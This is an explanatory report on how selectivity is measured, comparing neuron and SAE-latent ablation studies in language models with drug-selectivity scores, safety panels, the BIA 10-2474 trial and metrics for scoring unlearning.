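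The average over general text can also hide large losses, just as overall accuracy did in the image classifiers. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) show this problem in *Modularity in Transformers*. They applied a similar method to Mistral 7B, another language model. They removed neurons for one kind of text until accuracy on it fell by about 20%, then tested the model on many other kinds.

Most losses elsewhere were small, and many fell on related subjects. For example, removing neurons chosen for medical research papers reduced accuracy on questions about professional medicine to 65% of its original level. The exception was PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers. Removing the neurons chosen for it reduced accuracy on the proceedings of the European Parliament to 44% of its original level, but accuracy on PhilPapers itself only to 78%. Removing neurons chosen for the parliamentary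 text left accuracy on PhilPapers at 98%.

The ratio does not prevent such a result, because it compares the target with a single reference collection. A neuron can activate little on that collection as a whole and still be essential for a small part of it. Pochinkov and colleagues list the case as a failure of their method.

They also selected neurons in randomly initialised copies of the models. The pattern of which subjects shared neurons was similar to the pattern in the trained models, although the amounts of overlap differed. An untrained network has no skills for its neurons to specialise in, so these scores must partly reflect differences between the texts themselves.

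### Collapse after removing task-selective neurons

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons from four Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics or programming. They scored each neuron by

(average activation on the target task − average activation on distractor tasks) / standard deviation of its activation,

with question answering and everyday dialogue as the distractor tasks. They then compared three ways of removing equal shares of the neurons in every MLP block: the least task-selective first, the most task-selective first, or at random.

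Removing the least selective neurons did the least harm to the target task. In the larger mathematics model, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.2% with 10% of the neurons removed, and to 57.9% with 35% removed. Removing about 5% of the neurons, starting with the most selective, brought the models close to failure. With about 10% removed in this order, they lost all accuracy on the target task and often produced repetitive or meaningless text.

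The collapse alone does not support the conclusion that the neurons are specialised, though Siam and colleagues interpret it as strong evidence that they are. If the removed neurons had carried only mathematical skill, one would expect the models to write fluent prose with wrong answers. Their incoherent text suggests that they had also lost a more general ability, such as keeping track of what they had already written.

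The distractor tasks provide better evidence for specialisation. On question answering and dialogue, the models' outputs stayed relatively similar to the originals after the most selective neurons were removed, and changed more after the least selective were removed. This would be surprising if the most selective neurons supported all text generation equally. However, Siam and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were in meaning, not whether the answers were accurate. Two answers can be similar in wording and topic even if one gets the crucial fact wrong.

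Another of their results counts against using the score to separate specialised neurons from general ones. When they removed the *least* selective 30% of neurons from the larger mathematics model, it still solved 68.7% of the problems, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in a loop. In most of these cases, the loop began after the model had written a complete answer. Stopping after an answer is a general ability that a mathematics model also needs, and the model lost it when they removed neurons that seemed dispensable based on their scores.

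Siam and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures a neuron's relative activity, not its usefulness. In their example, a neuron with activations of 0.5 on the target task and 0.8 on the distractors has the same difference as one with activations of 0.1 and 0.4. If their standard deviations are equal, the two neurons get the same score, although the first is five times as active on the target task.

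The most plausible explanation is that the top-scoring neurons matter mainly on mathematical and programming prompts, but do more there than supply mathematics or programming. They may also help the model write coherently. Another possibility is that removing so many neurons that are unusually active on the target prompts caused abnormal activations in later layers. Random removal does not control for this, because random neurons are less active on those prompts. A fairer control would remove unselective neurons with the same total activity on the target task.

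### Shared neurons in reward models

A *reward model* scores a chatbot's possible replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models to give higher scores to helpful replies, harmless replies or both. For each objective, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on examples of that objective.

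Removing the harmlessness neurons from models trained only for harmlessness lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Removing the helpfulness neurons from the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each group of neurons promotes one objective and inhibits the other.

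Tanwar and Atanasova's detailed results allow a simpler explanation, which is that removing the neurons weakened the models' scores in general. On a test where the better of two replies was a refusal, removal lowered the harmlessness models' accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2%. On a companion test where the better reply was a helpful answer, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 32.8%. Both results moved towards the 50% that guessing would give. The scores also became weaker and clustered more closely around zero. A general weakening would produce both changes in accuracy even if the neurons inhibited nothing.

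About 50% of the neurons on either the helpfulness list or the harmlessness list were on both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. Tanwar and Atanasova then removed the shared neurons and the neurons unique to each objective from the models trained on both objectives. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
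|---|---|---|
| Shared by both objectives | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Selected only for harmlessness | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Selected only for helpfulness | 0.0 | −0.8 |

If the two lists are equally long, a 50% overlap makes the shared group twice as large as either of the others. This explains only part of the difference in damage, because removing the shared group also did more damage per neuron on both kinds of test.

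Removing the neurons unique to harmlessness barely affected harmlessness, even though they would look like the best candidates for a targeted edit. It did about 1.6 times as much damage to harmlessness as to helpfulness, whereas removing the shared neurons did 2.3 times as much. The losses from removing the unique neurons are too small for the exact ratio to mean much, but they give no sign that removing these neurons affects harmlessness more selectively than removing the shared ones.

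The selection used only high activity, so a neuron that is active on almost any text could qualify for both lists. The shared neurons may therefore have been so important because some of them do general work in reading text and producing scores. The group may also contain neurons that do different things for the two objectives. To investigate, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activations of the shared neurons from the single-objective models into the mixed model. They gave a test +1 if the helpfulness and harmlessness activations changed its result in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions.

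The average on harmlessness tests was −0.5 for shared neurons and +0.375 for random neurons, which suggests that some shared neurons carry conflicting signals. The conflict was much less clear on helpfulness tests, where the average for shared neurons was −0.039. The results fit both explanations, and the shared group may well be a mixture of general neurons and neurons that serve the two objectives differently.

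### Choosing candidates and testing them

Response scores are still useful because one pass through each dataset scores every neuron, whereas testing neurons individually requires a separate run for each. Language models can have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so testing them all on a broad set of tasks would take a great deal of compute. Scores can narrow them to a shortlist for testing. The experiments of Amjad and colleagues and of Ranadive and colleagues imply that this shortlist should be chosen by comparing neurons within a layer, using scores from the finished model rather than from an earlier stage of training.

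A neuron's selectivity score cannot establish that the neuron is safe to remove. A high score describes activity only on the inputs that the experimenter chose, and the neuron may be just as active on others. The score also does not measure how later layers use that activity, or what the neuron contributes in combination with other neurons. A neuron with a low score is no safer to remove, as the Qwen2.5 model's loss of the ability to stop shows.

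Even the intended effect of removing a neuron needs a direct test. In a well-known example of selectivity, researchers found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a later experiment in which removing that neuron had minimal impact on the model's ability to detect and label sentiment.

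One proposal is to state claims about what selective neurons do so that an ablation could refute them. For example, if neurons selective for curves are necessary for recognising round objects, then removing them should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and the loss should grow with the neurons' selectivity. The experimenter should also remove a curve-selective direction that runs across several neurons. If that does more damage than removing the individual neurons, the network relies more on the distributed representation than on those neurons. To test whether the neurons are also causally selective, meaning that removing them mainly affects round objects, the experimenter would need to add images without round objects and report the change in accuracy for each class.

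## How do drug developers measure selectivity and search for off-target effects?

A drug can bind its intended protein tightly and still act on dozens of others, a problem much like the one posed by selective neurons. Drug developers therefore test a drug on many proteins and compare the doses that help with the doses that harm. They can summarize the results as a single number in several ways, but each number covers only the proteins tested.

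### Binding strength

Pharmacologists call the protein that they want a drug to act on its *target*, and any other protein it acts on an *off-target*. They measure how tightly a drug binds a protein by the *dissociation constant*, Kd, which is the concentration of free drug at which half of the protein molecules have drug bound to them. If each protein molecule has one binding site, the share bound at concentration c is

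share bound = c / (c + Kd).

A small Kd therefore means tight binding. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar (nM), a drug occupies 91% of the copies of a protein for which its Kd is 1 nM, but only 1% of the copies of a protein for which its Kd is 1 micromolar (µM), or 1,000 nM.

The *IC50* is the concentration that halves a protein's activity. It is often easier to measure than Kd, but it depends on the conditions of the test. This matters for *kinases*, enzymes that transfer phosphate groups from the molecule ATP to other proteins. Many kinase drugs compete with ATP for the same pocket, so adding ATP raises the IC50. The Cheng–Prusoff equation gives the relationship as

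IC50 = Kd × (1 + [ATP]/Km),

where [ATP] is the concentration of ATP and Km is the concentration at which the enzyme works at half its maximum speed. Laboratories usually set the ATP concentration equal to Km, which makes the IC50 twice the Kd.

Cells contain far more ATP, about 5,000 µM according to *A theoretical entropy score as a single value to express inhibitor selectivity* (Uitdehaag and Zaman, 2011). Suppose a drug has the same Kd for two kinases, one with a Km of 10 µM and one with a Km of 100 µM. In the laboratory test, it inhibits both equally. In a cell, the equation multiplies the Kd by 501 for the first kinase and by 51 for the second, so the drug is about ten times more potent against the second, a difference the test did not show.

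### Comparing helpful and harmful doses

In cell experiments, the *selectivity index* is the concentration that is toxic to half the cells divided by the concentration that produces half of the wanted effect. An antiviral drug that halves viral growth at 1 µM and kills half the host cells at 100 µM has an index of 100. The equivalent for animals or patients is the *therapeutic index*, the dose that harms half of them divided by the dose that works in half of them.

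These ratios do not show how steeply benefit and harm rise with the dose. Suppose a drug works in half of patients at 10 mg and harms half at 100 mg, so its therapeutic index is 10. If both responses rise gradually, following D/(D + D₅₀), 30 mg helps 75% of patients and harms 23%. Here D is the dose and D₅₀ is the dose that affects half of patients. If both responses rise steeply, following D⁴/(D⁴ + D₅₀⁴), the index is still 10, but 30 mg helps 99% and harms 0.8%.

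A *safety margin* relates a laboratory result to the amount of drug in the body. Sutherland, Yonchev and colleagues (2023), in *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations*, calculate it as

safety margin = AC50 / peak free concentration in blood plasma at the highest approved dose.

The AC50 is the concentration at which a drug has half its maximum effect on a protein, whether it activates or inhibits the protein. "Free" drug is drug that is not bound to plasma proteins. If the AC50 is close to the Kd and the concentration around the protein matches that in plasma, the binding formula implies that half of the protein is bound at a margin of 1 and about 9% at a margin of 10.

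Two drugs in their data show why exposure matters. The cancer drug sunitinib had an AC50 below 10 µM in 51% of the tests, but its peak free concentration is only 0.0063 µM, and only its activity against its intended target had a margin below 10. The antibiotic cefepime had no AC50 below 10 µM, so it looked inactive. But its peak free concentration is 260 µM, high enough for six of its off-target activities to matter.

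### Scoring a drug across many proteins

Humans have more than 500 kinases with similar ATP pockets, and a drug designed for one often binds several. Pharmacologists have developed four common scores to summarise the results of testing a drug on a panel of kinases.

The *selectivity score*, S, is the fraction of the panel that the drug hits at a chosen threshold. S(3 µM), for example, is the number of kinases with a Kd below 3 µM divided by the number tested. Some researchers call this kind of fraction the selectivity index, although lower values are better, unlike with the ratio of toxic to effective concentrations. Drewry, Wells and colleagues (2017), in *Progress towards a public chemogenomic set for protein kinases*, defined their index as the fraction of kinases that a compound inhibits by more than 65% at 1 µM, and looked for values below 0.04.

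The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure a drug's selectivity. Researchers measure the percentage by which the drug inhibits each kinase in a panel at one concentration, sort the results and plot their running total. The coefficient is 0 if the drug inhibits every kinase equally and approaches 1 if it inhibits only one kinase in a large panel.

The Gini coefficient depends strongly on the drug's concentration. At 10 nM, a drug with a Kd of 1 nM for one kinase and 100 nM for another inhibits them by about 91% and 9%, and the Gini coefficient for this two-kinase panel is 0.41, out of a possible 0.5. At 1 µM, the drug inhibits them by 99.9% and 91%, and the coefficient falls to 0.02.

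The *partition index* avoids this by using Kd. Imagine mixing equal amounts of every kinase in the panel and adding a very small amount of the drug, so that no binding site fills up. The fraction of the drug that ends up on kinase i is

pᵢ = (1/Kdᵢ) / (1/Kd₁ + 1/Kd₂ + 1/Kd₃ + …).

The partition index is this fraction for one reference kinase, usually the one the drug binds most tightly. It does not measure how the rest of the drug is distributed.

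Uitdehaag and Zaman proposed the *selectivity entropy* to include the whole distribution:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …).

The entropy is 0 when all the drug binds to one kinase, and it rises as the drug spreads out across kinases. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally strong targets that would produce the same entropy. The table shows three of the scores for five imaginary drugs, each tested on 100 kinases, with negligible binding to any kinase not listed.

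| Kinases bound, with Kd | S(3 µM) | Partition index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 1 nM | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| One at 1 nM, one at 1 µM | 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.0079 |
| Two at 1 nM | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| One at 1 nM, ten at 10 nM | 0.11 | 0.5 | 1.84 |
| Three at 1 nM, two at 1 µM | 0.05 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

S(3 µM) is the same for a drug that binds two kinases at 1 nM as for one that binds one kinase at 1 nM and another a thousand times more weakly, but their entropies clearly differ. The partition index is 0.5 for both the drug with two equally strong targets and the drug with eleven, because half of each drug goes to the reference kinase. Their entropies are 0.69 and 1.84, equivalent to 2 and about 6.3 equally strong targets.

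Uitdehaag and Zaman print an entropy of 3.07 for the drug in the last row, but their formula gives 1.10. The entropy for five targets cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.61.

The choice of score also matters for real drugs. In a set of 38 inhibitors tested on 290 kinases, the cancer drugs imatinib and dasatinib both had a Gini coefficient of 0.79, but imatinib's entropy was 1.05 and dasatinib's was 3.21, equivalent to about 3 and 25 equally strong targets. When Uitdehaag and Zaman had 16 of the inhibitors retested by a different laboratory method, entropy was among the most consistent scores. The partition index varied more because an error in the reference kinase's Kd affects the whole result.

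### The limits of a single score

The entropy describes a trace of drug in a mixture, too little to fill up any binding site, but patients take doses large enough to fill many. The drug with Kd values of 1 nM and 1 µM has an entropy close to 0, yet at a free concentration of 10 µM it occupies more than 90% of each kinase.

Very tight binding to a few proteins can therefore make a drug look more selective than it is at higher doses. Sunitinib has a lower entropy than another inhibitor, AMG-706 (2.05 versus 2.36), even though it hits 57% of the panel at 3 µM and AMG-706 hits 9%. Sunitinib's score is low because it binds a few kinases extremely tightly, including one with a Kd of 0.075 nM.

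The entropy also stays the same if every Kd rises a thousandfold, although patients would then need far more drug. Other scores can make a weak compound look selective for a different reason. *The use of novel selectivity metrics in kinase research* (Bosc, Meyer and Bonnet, 2017) describes an inhibitor, CI-1040, whose tightest binding in a panel had a Kd of about 126 nM. With a threshold of 100 nM, its selectivity score is 0, apparently perfect, because it binds nothing in the panel that tightly. Bosc and colleagues left such compounds out of their ranking at that threshold.

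Every score depends on the panel. By entropy, the most selective of the 38 inhibitors was PI-103, at 0.05. PI-103 is known to inhibit two enzymes, PI3-kinase and mTOR, and it looked so selective because the panel did not include PI3-kinase. Panel size matters too. A drug that binds two kinases at 1 nM has the same entropy whether 10 or 100 kinases were tested, although two hits among 100 are stronger evidence of selectivity. S differs between the two cases, at 0.2 and 0.02, but the drug tested on 10 kinases might prove just as selective if someone tested the other 90.

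The four scores don't depend on which proteins a drug binds, except that the partition index requires a reference protein. A drug that binds only one protein scores perfectly even if it is the wrong one. Wang, Pulkkinen and Aittokallio (2022), in *Target-specific compound selectivity for multi-target drug discovery and repurposing*, therefore score each pairing of drug and protein separately. They measure binding as pKd, where each additional point means tenfold tighter binding. The score is the drug's pKd for the chosen protein minus its average pKd for all the other proteins. A second version subtracts the average for only the five proteins whose pKd is closest to that of the chosen one, which shows whether the drug binds the chosen protein more tightly than those five.

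In their data, CEP-701 bound the kinase MEK1 more tightly than any other compound did, but it also bound many other kinases tightly. AZD-6244 bound MEK1 less tightly than CEP-701 did, but it bound no other kinase as tightly as MEK1. A developer who wanted to inhibit only MEK1 would prefer AZD-6244, although ranking compounds by how tightly they bind MEK1 would put CEP-701 first.

A good selectivity score does not guarantee a successful drug either. Uitdehaag and Zaman compared kinase inhibitors by their progress through clinical trials and found that marketed drugs were on average no more selective than discontinued ones. Drugs in the last phase of trials were significantly less selective. Each group contained only six to ten drugs, nearly all for cancer, where blocking several kinases at once may help a drug work. The comparison is too small to settle how much selectivity matters in other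 diseases, but it does show that some off-target activity can be harmless or even useful.

### Standard safety panels

Developers usually look for off-target effects by testing a drug candidate on a fixed panel of proteins with known links to side effects, a practice called *secondary pharmacology*. They do this before human trials, when chemists can still change the molecule.

*The Missing Enzymes* (Maciag and Karamyan, 2025) reports that only one such test is compulsory for both American and European regulators. It measures a drug's effect on hERG, a channel that carries potassium out of heart cells and helps them reset after each beat. Blocking hERG can delay the reset, which appears on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval, and can cause a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. Developers must also test drugs that act on the brain against proteins linked to abuse potential.

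A drug can pass the hERG test and still be linked to heart rhythm problems. Sutherland and colleagues name several drugs, including alfuzosin and olanzapine, that had no hERG activity below 10 µM but are associated with a prolonged QT interval in side-effect records. These drugs are active on other receptors, but whether this causes the prolonged QT interval is controversial.

Since regulators leave most of the choice to companies, researchers at AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer proposed a shared panel in a 2012 paper. The panel, often named after the paper's lead author, Bowes, has 44 proteins: 24 receptors in the cell membrane, eight ion channels, six enzymes, three neurotransmitter transporters, two hormone receptors in the cell nucleus and one kinase. The researchers chose proteins with known links to side effects or toxicity.

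### Testing the panels against known side effects

Data from Novartis allowed Sutherland and colleagues to examine whether these links are reliable. Over several years, the company tested 1,958 drugs in 200 laboratory tests, using at least eight concentrations for each combination of drug and test. No drug went through every test, and the median was 66 tests per drug. The resulting Secondary Pharmacology Database includes inactive results, which scientific papers often omit.

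Those omissions distort the public record. ChEMBL is a public database of results from published papers. Of the combinations that Novartis found inactive up to 10 µM and that also had a ChEMBL entry, 66% had a typical published value below 10 µM. Different test methods may explain some of the disagreement, but the pattern also fits a preference for publishing positive results.

The researchers had estimates of peak free plasma concentration for 937 drugs. The table gives the median safety margins and the share of the protein that would be bound at each margin, according to the simple formula.

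| Type of activity | Median safety margin | Share bound at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| On the intended target | 2.4 | 29% |
| Off-target, already published | 80 | 1.2% |
| Off-target, not previously published | 353 | 0.3% |

Most off-target activities in the database therefore occur only at concentrations well above those that patients reach. But the database contains so many activities that there are still many exceptions. Sutherland and colleagues counted 1,201 off-target activities with margins of 10 or less, 684 of them unpublished. For instance, the sleeping pill zolpidem, which acts on a receptor for the neurotransmitter GABA, also binds a muscarinic receptor with an AC50 of 0.21 µM. This may explain why some users report difficulty focusing their eyes, a common effect of drugs that block muscarinic receptors.

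A cut-off of 10 is also a rough guide. Of 429 margins for *intended* targets, 28% were above 10, and 12% were above 50. If a drug can produce its intended effect at such a margin, an off-target effect could occur at one too. Some of these margins may be high because the drug concentrates in tissue or needs to affect only a small share of its target.

Sutherland and colleagues next tested 719 links between proteins and side effects that earlier reviews had proposed. For each link, they compared the activity of drugs that cause the side effect with the activity of drugs that do not. They identified the side effects from product labels and reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 719 links, 240 were statistically significant, 20 were marginal, and the other 459 (64%) were not significant.

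Many of those 459 links may still be real. The researchers built a statistical model to estimate which links their data could have confirmed, based on features such as the number of drugs with strong activity on the protein. It classed 414 of the 459 as unlikely to reach significance with the available data. The other 45 are more doubtful, because the data should have been good enough to detect them. These include proposed links between heart failure and the activation of three receptors. Results varied greatly between proteins. For the muscarinic receptor that zolpidem binds, the data supported 30 of 34 proposed links.

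Safety margins were less useful for this purpose than the researchers had expected. Raw AC50 values supported more links, even on a measure that should be less sensitive to the smaller number of drugs with known concentrations. This helps developers, who seldom know the concentration in patients at an early stage. However, a statistical link can arise because related proteins bind the same drugs. Of 12 drugs listed as causing an adrenal disorder, eight acted on both the glucocorticoid and progesterone receptors. Activity on either receptor predicted the disorder, but a model that considered both kept only the glucocorticoid receptor because the progesterone receptor added no information.

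### What a fixed list leaves out

A panel can detect activity only on the proteins it contains, and the usual selection underrepresents enzymes other than kinases. Maciag and Karamyan searched 3,849 articles from two leading pharmacology journals and found 85 that reported testing a new drug candidate on at least 30 proteins. Enzymes other than kinases made up only 11% of the proteins tested, although they make up 31% of the human proteins that approved small-molecule drugs are designed to act on. Nineteen of the 85 studies (22%) tested none of these enzymes.

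The recommended Bowes panel seems to have shaped what researchers test. Maciag and Karamyan counted 131 different enzymes across the 85 studies, but the six tested most often were the six on the panel. Most others appeared in only one or a few studies. When a candidate's intended target was an enzyme, the share of enzymes in the screen rose to 18%, perhaps because developers focus most on proteins similar to the target.

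Some proteins are missing for practical reasons. Drewry and colleagues surveyed ten commercial laboratories and found tests for 436 of the 518 human kinases. Nearly half of those without a test are pseudokinases, many of which lack the usual enzyme activity, though a drug can still bind them. Drewry and colleagues also expected a compound to hit more kinases as the number tested grew, so they set stricter selectivity limits for a collection tested on 232 kinases than for one tested on 392.

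### The BIA 10-2474 trial

In January 2016, a clinical trial in Rennes, France, showed how serious an unexplained drug effect can be. The trial tested BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial that blocks the enzyme fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH). FAAH breaks down anandamide, a natural signalling molecule that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Bial hoped that raising anandamide levels would help with conditions such as pain and anxiety.

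In the first part of the trial, 84 healthy volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg, daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days, or 40 mg in a test of how food affected the drug (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*). The investigators reported no adverse effects. The next group took 50 mg a day. After five or six doses, volunteers developed severe neurological symptoms. One died, and four others went to hospital.

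Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, argue that a rare individual sensitivity could not explain harm to most of the group that took 50 mg a day. They suggest that the drug or one of its breakdown products might have accumulated, since single doses of 100 mg had caused no serious harm. Blocking FAAH itself was an unlikely cause, because other FAAH inhibitors had been safe in trials and mice bred without the enzyme were healthy.

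Suspicion therefore fell on other proteins. In 2017, van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues, in *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins…*, searched for them without choosing the individual proteins in advance. FAAH belongs to the *serine hydrolases*, a large family of enzymes that share a reactive site. Chemists have probes that attach to this site in most members of the family. The search had four steps:

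1. The researchers gave human cells either the drug or an inactive solvent.
2. They broke the cells open and added a probe, which attached to every serine hydrolase whose reactive site the drug had not already blocked.
3. They pulled out the proteins carrying the probe and identified them by mass spectrometry.
4. They looked for enzymes that the probe had captured at least twice as often in untreated cells as in treated ones. The drug had probably blocked these.

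The researchers compared BIA 10-2474 with PF-04457845, a FAAH inhibitor that had caused no serious harm in trials. At 0.2 µM both drugs looked selective. At 10 and 50 µM, PF-04457845's only major off-target among about 60 serine hydrolases was the closely related enzyme FAAH2. BIA 10-2474 blocked several more, including enzymes that process fats. They then measured the IC50 for individual enzymes in living cells.

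| Enzyme | BIA 10-2474, IC50 in µM | PF-04457845, IC50 in µM |
|---|---|---|
| FAAH (intended target) | 0.049 | 0.011 |
| ABHD6 | 0.081 | more than 10 |
| FAAH2 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| CES2 | 2.0 | more than 10 |

BIA 10-2474 blocked ABHD6 at only 1.7 times the concentration it needed to block its intended target, FAAH. For PF-04457845, the ratio was more than 900. ABHD6 is not among the six enzymes on the Bowes panel, so a developer who relied on that panel would have missed it.

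The dose made the poor selectivity more dangerous. The volunteers who fell ill had taken 10 to 50 times the dose needed to block FAAH. A dose just sufficient to block FAAH might have spared CES2, which takes about 40 times the concentration to inhibit, but a dose 50 times larger could affect it. These ratios are approximate because the drug binds FAAH permanently and inhibition depends on how long the exposure lasts.

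The IC50 of BIA 10-2474 for FAAH was 7.5 µM in broken-up cells, about 150 times as high as in living cells. Testing the drug only in broken-up cells would have made it seem far weaker than it was.

The researchers also exposed human neurons to each drug at about 20 times its peak concentration in people. BIA 10-2474 changed the amounts of 54 of the 161 fats measured, while PF-04457845 mainly changed the ones that FAAH normally breaks down. This makes it plausible that the off-targets contributed to the harm. Inherited defects in one of them, PNPLA6, cause degenerative diseases of the nervous system, but BIA 10-2474 inhibited PNPLA6 only weakly, with an IC50 of 11 µM even after 24 hours.

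The cause remains unproved. van Esbroeck and colleagues state that they cannot attribute the harm to any of the enzymes from their data. Couttas and colleagues still describe the mechanism as conjectural ten years after the trial. They also report that animal studies had found loss of coordination, damaged nerve fibres and deaths at high doses, although most of these results became public only after the trial. The profiling identified off-targets that a standard panel would have missed, but the animal studies may have given an earlier warning.

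This method can also miss off-targets. The probe detects only serine hydrolases, and BIA 10-2474 might also have acted on other kinds of protein. *Bioorthogonal Reactions in Activity-Based Protein Profiling* explains that this kind of profiling requires the drug to form a permanent chemical bond with the protein. If a drug binds reversibly, chemists must first modify it so that it forms such a bond, for example when exposed to light.

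### Genome-wide and proteome-wide screens

A fixed panel is even less suitable for newer kinds of treatment, because their off-target effects do not always begin with a drug binding a protein. In CRISPR gene editing, for example, a short guide RNA directs a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, but the enzyme can also cut sites that differ from the intended one by a few letters.

Developers can search the genome by computer for sequences similar to the target and then check those sites in edited cells, but this again covers only sites chosen in advance. Genome-wide methods detect cuts wherever they occur. In GUIDE-seq, researchers supply short pieces of DNA that a living cell inserts into its broken DNA during repair, marking the cuts. In CIRCLE-seq, they let the enzyme cut purified DNA in a test tube. This can reveal very rare cuts, but it also finds sites that the enzyme never reaches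 in a cell because proteins package the DNA there. Even a confirmed cut may be harmless, depending on what that part of the genome does.

*RNA interference* stops a gene's messenger RNA from producing protein, while a *protein degrader* attaches a target protein to the cell's disposal system. Both can unintentionally lower the amounts of other proteins. *A proteomic platform to identify off-target proteins associated with therapeutic modalities* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard binding panels do not apply to RNA interference. For degraders, the panels cover only part of the risk because they measure binding and not the resulting loss of protein. Measuring messenger RNA does not solve the problem, because its level is a poor guide to the amount of protein.

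The researchers, then at the drug company Amgen, proposed measuring thousands of proteins at once in human cells. They used genetic and drug databases to select 2,813 proteins linked to the heart, blood vessels, lungs, nervous system or mental health. No single type of cell makes all of them, so the researchers searched data on 932 cell lines for a small set that would cover as many as possible. In the four cell lines they chose, the genes for about 80% of the selected proteins are active. Mass spectrometry could measure more than 10,000 proteins in these cells, including 1,828 of the 2,813, but it missed about a third of the selected proteins.

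A wider screen also finds more changes than developers can investigate, so they need a way to decide which ones matter. A Johnson & Johnson team with some of the same members took up this problem in *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Conventional panels contain about 70 to 200 proteins. By combining nine databases, the team linked 11,713 proteins to possible harm in 22 organs or types of disorder. That is more than half of all human proteins, counting one for each gene, so inclusion on the list is a poor guide to how dangerous a change would be. The team also chose a core panel of 500 by ranking proteins on how specific they are to particular tissues and how similar they are in humans and laboratory animals. These criteria help with planning animal studies, but they do not directly measure the severity of harm.

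Liu and colleagues checked the full list against a separate database of genes and diseases. The two agreed on the organs linked to the proteins in 78% of cases. The check was only partly independent, because the two collections may share some sources. It also cannot establish what will happen when a drug changes one of these proteins in a patient, because other genes or pathways may compensate and leave no visible effect.

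## How should the selectivity of an ablation be scored?

When researchers test an ablation on several behaviours, they usually condense the changes into a single score, much as pharmacologists do with a drug's results on a panel of kinases. Two units can tie on one score while other scores rank them in opposite orders, so choosing a score also means judging which pattern of harm is worse.

### The forget-retain ratio

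A common score divides the damage to the forget set by the damage to the retain set. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, use it to test whether suppressing SAE latents can make a language model forget facts about one invented author and keep those about others. Let F be the prediction loss that the intervention adds on the forget set, and R the loss it adds on the retain set. Then

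ratio = (F + ε) / (R + ε),

where ε is 0.00001 and prevents division by zero. When both losses are positive, a ratio above 1 means that the forget set suffered more. The activity ratio that Pochinkov and Schoots used to choose neurons has a similar form, but this one compares losses after the intervention, so it measures causal selectivity.

The losses are in *nats*, the unit of prediction loss based on natural logarithms. If an ablation adds 0.50 nats per word, the model's probability for the correct next word typically falls to e^(−0.5), or 61%, of its former value. An added loss of 0.05 nats leaves it at 95%.

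The ratio behaves badly when either loss is close to zero or negative, as these invented results show.

| Loss added on the forget set | Loss added on the retain set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.0001 | 4,546 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50,001 |
| 0.50 | −0.0001 | −5,556 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| −0.50 | −0.05 | 10 |

The ablations with ratios of 4,546, 50,001 and −5,556 are practically identical, because their retain losses differ by at most 0.0002 nats. Of these, the one that slightly improves performance on the retain set gets the worst ratio in the table. An ablation that does almost nothing scores 9.2, nearly as well as one that adds 0.50 nats to the target loss. The ablation in the last row has a ratio of 10 even though it made the model better at the behaviour it was meant to stop.

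Averaging many ratios makes this worse, since a few cases with tiny retain losses can dominate the average. In GPT-2 Medium, Hatua and colleagues found a mean ratio of 2.92 ± 0.19 for SAEs with about 32,000 latents and 3.48 ± 0.86 for SAEs with twice as many. A few extreme ratios might explain the much wider interval for the larger SAEs. Reporting F and R separately avoids the problem and requires only one extra number.

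### SAEBench's four tests of selectivity

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight kinds of test for SAEs, and four of them measure some form of selectivity.

The *unlearning score* measures how far the target behaviour can be reduced while collateral loss stays within a set limit. The researchers pick latents that are often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely active on Wikipedia articles. When one of these latents activates, they set it to a negative value, which goes further than ablation. They try 16 combinations of settings, keep those that leave accuracy on unrelated exam questions above 0.99, and report the lowest accuracy on hazardous-biology questions among them. Both accuracies count only questions that the original model answers correctly under every ordering of the options, so the limit allows the edited model to fail fewer than 1% of these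 unrelated questions.

This score has no denominator that can approach zero, and it matches the developer's usual goal of getting the largest effect with tolerable damage. But the unrelated questions cover only American history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so a model could lose its ability to use French without affecting the score. Picking the lowest of 16 results also favours settings that scored well by chance, unless someone confirms the chosen setting on new questions.

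*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a biased *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. For example, the researchers train a probe to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so the probe learns to rely partly on gender. They then zero the latents most closely linked to gender and test the probe on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

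(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before).

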